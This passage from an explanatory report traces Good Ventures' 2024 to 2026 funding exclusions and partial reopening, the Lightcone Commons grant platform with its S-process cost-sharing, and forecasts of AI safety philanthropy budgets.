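Moskovitz wanted new donors to join Open Philanthropy, but Habryka doubted that its staff could serve them without protecting Moskovitz's interests. In the November 2024 exchange, Habryka said he expected the staff to drift toward Good Ventures' opinions wherever it had strong feelings about reputation, because long disagreements would damage a relationship they depended on. He thought they would then misjudge how cost-effective such projects were without anyone telling them to, so even their honest advice to a new donor would be biased.

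He also suspected that a group that publicly criticized Good Ventures or Moskovitz would find it harder to get a grant, though he called this only his best guess. Muehlhauser had written that Open Philanthropy was happy to fund people who disagreed with it. Habryka agreed, but thought this was much less true of Good Ventures.

The forum user conflictaverse had earlier written that they suspected some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also did not want to support the dropped areas. The user based this on conversations with people who dealt with those leaders. If the suspicion was right, a new donor interested in those areas might get lukewarm advice even if Moskovitz had no influence.

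Moskovitz thought different donors could fund different areas. He said Open Philanthropy already had other donors and that, as far as he knew, he did not get in their way. He added that the arrangement would fail if other donors didn't believe it was possible or if the staff acted as though it wasn't.

Some evidence suggests that the staff could act for other donors. They helped find money for groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding, and in October 2025 they openly advertised conservative policy groups as a good opportunity for other donors. This doesn't rule out the drift that Habryka described, because outsiders wouldn't see projects that the staff underrated and never recommended.

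The couple also remained part of Open Philanthropy's governance. In early 2025 Tuna's title changed from president to chair, and the organization said her responsibilities would stay the same.

A new donor also had to consider how Good Ventures would respond. If someone gave $5 million to a program that Good Ventures already supported, Good Ventures could shift $5 million of its own spending from that program to other work, and the new donor would in effect have paid for the other work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this risk in its March 2025 review and said it did not yet have clear principles for handling it, beyond being upfront with donors and agreeing on safeguards case by case. A donor who paid for work that Good Ventures had refused to fund avoided the problem, since Good Ventures had no spending there to withdraw.

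Donors who were still uneasy could instead get advice from Longview Philanthropy or the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which both choose grants independently of Open Philanthropy. The October 2025 appeal itself recommended both. Open Philanthropy said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some technical safety research before Open Philanthropy expanded its own funding.

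## Good Ventures reopens some areas and Moskovitz joins a Lightcone funding round, October 2025 to December 2026

On October 1, 2025, Berger announced in a forum comment that Good Ventures would now consider some of the work it had ruled out in June 2024. Another user reposted the comment 12 days later because they thought some people had missed it.

Berger wrote that Good Ventures was open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. His staff had not yet decided where that work should sit in the organization or whether to invite applications publicly. Good Ventures would also consider more kinds of conservative AI policy work than before, and one or two other small fields, such as macrostrategy. It would judge all of these case by case for now, and he hoped to explain its limits more clearly over time.

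The change was therefore most definite for digital minds. The founder of a conservative policy group still could not tell beforehand whether Good Ventures would consider a proposal, and Habryka thought that uncertainty had kept people from applying. In the same month, Open Philanthropy appealed for more AI safety donors and still cited certain conservative policy groups as an example of good work that Good Ventures turned down.

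Berger did not mention the rationality community, invertebrates or wild animals. He gave macrostrategy only as an example, so he may have had another small area in mind. When Habryka appealed for donations to Lightcone that December, he did not expect any money from Good Ventures.

Berger also played down the news, saying he did not think any of it was "a huge update" because Open Philanthropy was working with a growing number of other donors. He expected to find money for the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. That may have been true of a single outstanding project, but it was less true of digital minds as a field, where Longview's 2025 round left about $2.5 million of vetted projects unfunded.

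It is unclear which grants followed. Berger named none, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until that November) does not publish all of its AI safety grants, and another donor could have paid for any new grant in these areas. Forethought, which Coefficient Giving endorsed to donors after the change, is the most likely beneficiary in macrostrategy.

### A funding platform run by Lightcone

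The rationality community got its own opening nine months later, and it came from Moskovitz personally. In July 2026 Habryka announced a platform on which donors can share the work and the cost of making grants, in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). He listed the money he tentatively expected for the first round:

| Funder | Expected for the first round |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if other funders supplied another $10 million |
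| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the first round went well |
| An anonymous donor | At least $3 million |
| A second anonymous donor | At least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

These sums add up to a little over $24 million, near the top of the $15 million to $25 million that Habryka thought the round would give out. Moskovitz's share was about a fifth, but it may have mattered more than that because, without it, the funders other than Tallinn come to about $9.3 million, just short of the $10 million that Tallinn required. The round did not depend on Moskovitz, though, since the two anonymous donors might have given more than their minimums.

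Habryka listed the money under Moskovitz's name and did not mention Good Ventures, so it is unclear which of Moskovitz's accounts it would come from. Whatever the source, his joining the round did not mean that Good Ventures had dropped its exclusion of the rationality community or that Coefficient Giving's staff had recommended the funding.

Habryka recruits evaluators to study the applications and rank them. He had confirmed seven for the first round, including himself. The others were MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares; Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI; Caleb Parikh, who runs both funds in the table; and the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Some of the seven came from groups that Habryka believed could not get Good Ventures' money, and they would now advise on how to give away Moskovitz's money. Habryka also hoped to recruit people from elsewhere,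 such as Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI safety at Coefficient Giving.

Applications for the first round closed on August 23, 2026, and Habryka planned to announce recommendations by October 23. By mid-November, the funders had decided on the first round's grants, and Lightcone Commons was inviting visitors to its website to read a report on the round. The $5 million was a plan from July and may not be the amount Moskovitz finally gave. By November, the platform was also handling applications for a separate Epistemics Fund, sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Those applications also enter the platform's ordinary round.

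### How the funders split a bill

The platform uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) S-process. SFF says the S stands for "Simulation" because evaluators and funders can simulate what would happen if the funders delegated their money differently.

Each funder begins by writing down the order in which they would spend money if they were the only funder. They rank uses of the next dollar rather than whole organizations. For example, a funder might think that the first $200,000 for a research group is the best use of money in the round, but that the next dollar would do more good at a training program. They would then give the research group $200,000, move on to the training program, and continue down the list until the budget ran out.

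A funder can rank evaluators this way as well as projects. A funder who trusts one evaluator most might let that person direct the first $2 million, then split the next $2 million between that evaluator and another. Each evaluator's own ranking determines where their share goes.

When two funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $10 million and another has $5 million. The larger is willing to give a project up to $450,000, and the smaller up to $300,000. Both want to fund the first $300,000, so they split it two to one, with the larger paying $200,000 and the smaller $100,000. The larger then pays the last $150,000 alone, which brings its share to $350,000 of the project's $450,000.

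By cooperating, the larger funder saves $100,000 of the $450,000 it would have paid alone, and the smaller saves $200,000 of the $300,000 it would have paid. Both can spend the savings further down their lists.

The arrangement is meant to solve a common problem in philanthropy, where each donor would like someone else to pay first for projects that everybody wants. Donors are still tempted to hide their interest in a project. If the smaller funder in the example did so, the larger would pay the whole $450,000, and the smaller would have another $100,000 for projects that nobody else liked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), acknowledged that people could game the process somewhat, but thought they could not do so without being obvious. He knew the process well from having been an SFF evaluator four times, but he was also about to be a paid evaluator on the new platform.

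### What a funder controls

Funders on the platform can see all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit money. They can restrict their money however they like, bring their own evaluators, ignore evaluators, or leave. When one funder changes a budget or a ranking, the others can respond, and the round ends only when every funder has approved their final list of grants. They then have two months to pay, and anyone who doesn't is barred from future rounds.

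No funder or evaluator can block a grant by another funder, because Habryka wants people with very different worldviews to use the platform. If each of eight funders could veto any grant, the round could support only projects that none of them objected to, and a donor with unusual interests would have little reason to join. Without vetoes, funders need to agree only on how to split the cost of projects that more than one of them wants to support.

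A funder could in theory delay a round by refusing to approve their own list. Habryka said that if the changes went in circles he would look for a compromise or remove someone, though he thought this very unlikely. He also kept the right to refuse to send a particular grant through Lightcone's nonprofit or company, but the funder could still pay the grantee directly.

These rules met one of Moskovitz's demands from 2024, that he have agency over his grants. They also let a funder keep all the old exclusions, so Moskovitz could join and still refuse to fund LessWrong, a conference with speakers he loathes, or research on insects. The platform's website includes a complaint that funders often "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees", but its rules allow them to do so with their own money.

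The rules offer less protection from other people's grants. If Lightcone Commons made a grant as divisive as the one that SFF evaluators asked to disown in 2025, a journalist could fairly write that Moskovitz had taken part in the round. He would not have paid for the grant, but in the example above, the smaller funder's presence freed $100,000 for the larger one to spend on anything. A donor who feels responsible for the indirect effects of money might find that uncomfortable.

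### Time and trust

Moskovitz had also complained in 2024 that his grants took too much of his time. Habryka estimated that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator could finish a round in two or three hours plus an introductory call. He suggested about 10 hours for a funder who must choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and 50 for one who wants to choose projects directly. With a round every three months, the 10-hour option would take about 40 hours a year.

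This helps only if the funder trusts the evaluators. Moskovitz had written that he did not sufficiently trust even Open Philanthropy's judgment, though its staff had advised him for more than a decade. The platform lets him choose among advisers and read their arguments with each other, so he could direct money through the ones he agrees with and drop the others after one round. But some of the seven come from the community whose judgment he had objected to. He could avoid this problem by bringing his own evaluator, but nothing in the announcement shows whether he did.

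Evaluators are short of time too. Mowshowitz wrote that in SFF's 2026 round, he and his colleagues each had more than 200 applications to review, even after an initial filter. SFF asked for 30 hours of work, and he had sometimes spent several times that in its rounds. He said there was no way to keep so many applications in his head, and that the process "was clearly breaking down".

Lightcone Commons lets evaluators stick to subjects they know. Mowshowitz planned to leave out most projects outside his main interests. This should make the rankings better informed, but a project in an unfashionable field might get no serious attention from any evaluator. In SFF's process, at least one evaluator looked into each application.

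Lightcone's staff also have some influence over where the money goes. They read every application first and rate it from one to five stars, and Habryka chooses any evaluators the funders don't bring themselves. One LessWrong commenter asked whether the staff's criteria would determine where a significant share of the funding goes. The funders make the final decisions, but evaluators who can't read everything will probably start with the highest-rated applications.

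### What Lightcone gets from it

When Good Ventures funded LessWrong, it paid for programmers, moderators and servers. Most of the money it might give through Lightcone Commons would go to other organizations, and Lightcone would receive only a fee. Funders pay an extra 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they followed. Habryka charges large funders less.

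At the full rate, Lightcone would receive $150,000 from $5 million of grants by Moskovitz, or $300,000 from $10 million over a year. The 2023 grant had provided about $1.3 million a year for LessWrong and exploratory projects. Joining the platform was therefore a much smaller commitment to Lightcone than renewing that grant would have been.

The fee could still become important if the platform grows. A $20 million round would bring in $600,000, and four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million, slightly more than the gap in Lightcone's 2026 budget. Much of this would go to screening applications, checking grantees, sending the money, and the AI tools that evaluators use. Discounts for large funders would also reduce the revenue.

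The platform's rules do not prevent funders from also supporting Lightcone's other work. If an evaluator ranked LessWrong highly, a funder who followed that evaluator would be paying for LessWrong. Habryka and other evaluators also have ties to groups that might apply, such as Lightcone and MIRI. Habryka did not restrict which organizations an evaluator may recommend, so funders must largely decide for themselves how much to trust, for example, Soares's opinion of MIRI.

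A reader of Mowshowitz's post found it strange that an organization so often close to bankruptcy was launching a service for donors, and worried about what would happen to the field if it failed. The risk is smaller than with an ordinary fund because the funders keep their money until a round ends and can then pay grantees directly. Habryka also plans to publish the software so that someone else could run a copy.

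### Why Moskovitz might have joined

Berger gave no reason for Good Ventures' change in October 2025. Habryka did not say why Moskovitz had joined the platform, but told applicants that Moskovitz's most recent essay about his giving was probably the best guide to his perspective. *Our Story*, by Moskovitz and Tuna, describes how they came to give away more than $5 billion but does not discuss the 2024 withdrawal or the later reopening.

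Joining the Lightcone round was consistent with what Moskovitz had said in 2024. He preferred that new donors work with Open Philanthropy, but he wrote that he had not wanted to create a Good Ventures "hegemony" and that a future with "a bunch of different orgs" was also fine with him. Through Lightcone Commons, he can pay for part of a project while other donors pay the rest and help choose it, which is close to the sharing of work he had asked for.

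The couple also seem to have become more worried about AI. Tuna told Stanford PACS in 2026 that for most of her time in philanthropy she had not felt the urgency of AI safety as her colleagues did, but that it had become very real to her as AI advanced. She said she now thought it especially important to let the people with the deepest understanding set the direction, even when this led somewhere less intuitive to her. She was describing her own views on AI safety in general, so her remarks are a weak basis for explaining her husband's grants.

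There was also more money to give, and in March 2026 Berger wrote that Good Ventures was "eager to accelerate" its giving. The $5 million was a small experiment for such a large donor, and Moskovitz could withdraw before the round ended. His participation is good evidence that he was willing to work with Habryka again, but much weaker evidence that he had changed his mind about the rationality community.

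### How fast the money was growing

A mid-2026 digest of AI safety funders on the Effective Altruism Forum put Coefficient Giving's grants at about $400 million in 2025 and forecast around $1 billion for 2026. It described many of its numbers as best guesses. The 2026 figures below are all forecasts or plans, and Longview's is an extrapolation.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
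|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | The digest's forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An estimate from the foundation's announced grants and plans |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A plan mentioned in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | The middle of its planned range, $20 million to $40 million |
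| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | The expected size of the first round |

The columns do not add up to a total for the field, because some money appears in more than one row. The $400 million counts only grants that Coefficient Giving made public, so the true figure for 2025 is probably higher and the growth somewhat slower than it looks. The 2026 forecast is also very ambitious, because AI safety alone would have to receive about as much as Coefficient Giving directed to all its causes in 2025, which was just over $1 billion.

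Longview's figure is the least reliable. The total on its website rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The digest doubled that increase to get about $350 million for the year, but large donors do not give at a steady rate, and a few big gifts in the spring could account for much of the rise. Even if Longview had directed nothing in the second half of the year, its total would still have nearly tripled since the end of 2025.

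### Which of the excluded groups could share in it

Digital minds research has the best funding prospects. Good Ventures will consider funding it, and Longview has a Digital Minds Fund (possibly its earlier Digital Sentience Fund under a new name). Longview has not published what share of its money goes to this work, but 1% of $350 million would be $3.5 million, enough to fund all the vetted projects it had to leave unfunded in 2025. Macroscopic Ventures, which also supports AI welfare research, planned to more than triple its giving.

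For conservative AI policy groups, the answer depends on how Good Ventures uses its case-by-case rule. They have an advantage over the rationality groups because Coefficient Giving's staff have said publicly that they want to fund more of this work and have looked for donors to pay for it.

Most of the growth came from sources the rationality groups had the least reason to expect money from. SFF, their main alternative to Good Ventures, planned to give about as much in 2026 as in 2025. If Lightcone Commons added a full $20 million, the two funds' combined giving would grow 43%, from about $35 million to $50 million, while Coefficient Giving's AI grants more than doubled. The 43% may overstate the growth, because Tallinn supplies much of the money for both funds and may have moved some of it from one to the other.

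These groups could also apply to newer donors, and Lightcone has had some success doing so. Manifund lists $238,000 raised for Lightcone, including $135,000 from four of the experts Manifund gives budgets to. The total is about an eighth of what Lightcone needed for 2026 on top of Lighthaven's revenue.

Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Mowshowitz expected large donations from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic went public in November 2026. He hoped that Lightcone Commons would reach these donors before they settled into funding only safe, conventional choices. Their donations could help the excluded groups more than Moskovitz's $5 million, because most of these donors have no history with those groups and no earlier decision to reverse.

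The speed of all this worried some people who remembered the FTX Future Fund. Nathan Young wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026) that the field might again be in "a period of freewheeling regranting much like 2022", and asked what Lightcone Commons could do to make it go better. The platform lets a funder give trusted people a budget to spend immediately on their own authority. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the project is then recommended for funding in the next round, the first $10,000 of that funding goes back into that person's budget. Immediate spending helps people with urgent projects, but it also lets one person approve a grant before anyone else has checked it, unless the funder has asked for a review.

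Young wanted a way for people to report harmful behavior in the community, and Austin Chen of Manifund suggested an "AI safety court" that could settle allegations for many organizations. Lightcone Commons asks evaluators only for basic checks against fraud. A system without vetoes probably needs more than that, since a donor who knows of a serious problem with a grantee can warn other donors but cannot stop them from funding it.

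The new money also depends heavily on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance was "not that low". Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were both heavily exposed to AI, in which case a crash would hit old and new donors at the same time. Another commenter suggested that this might be fine, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That may be true for the field as a whole, but Lightcone would still owe $1 million a year in interest on Lighthaven.
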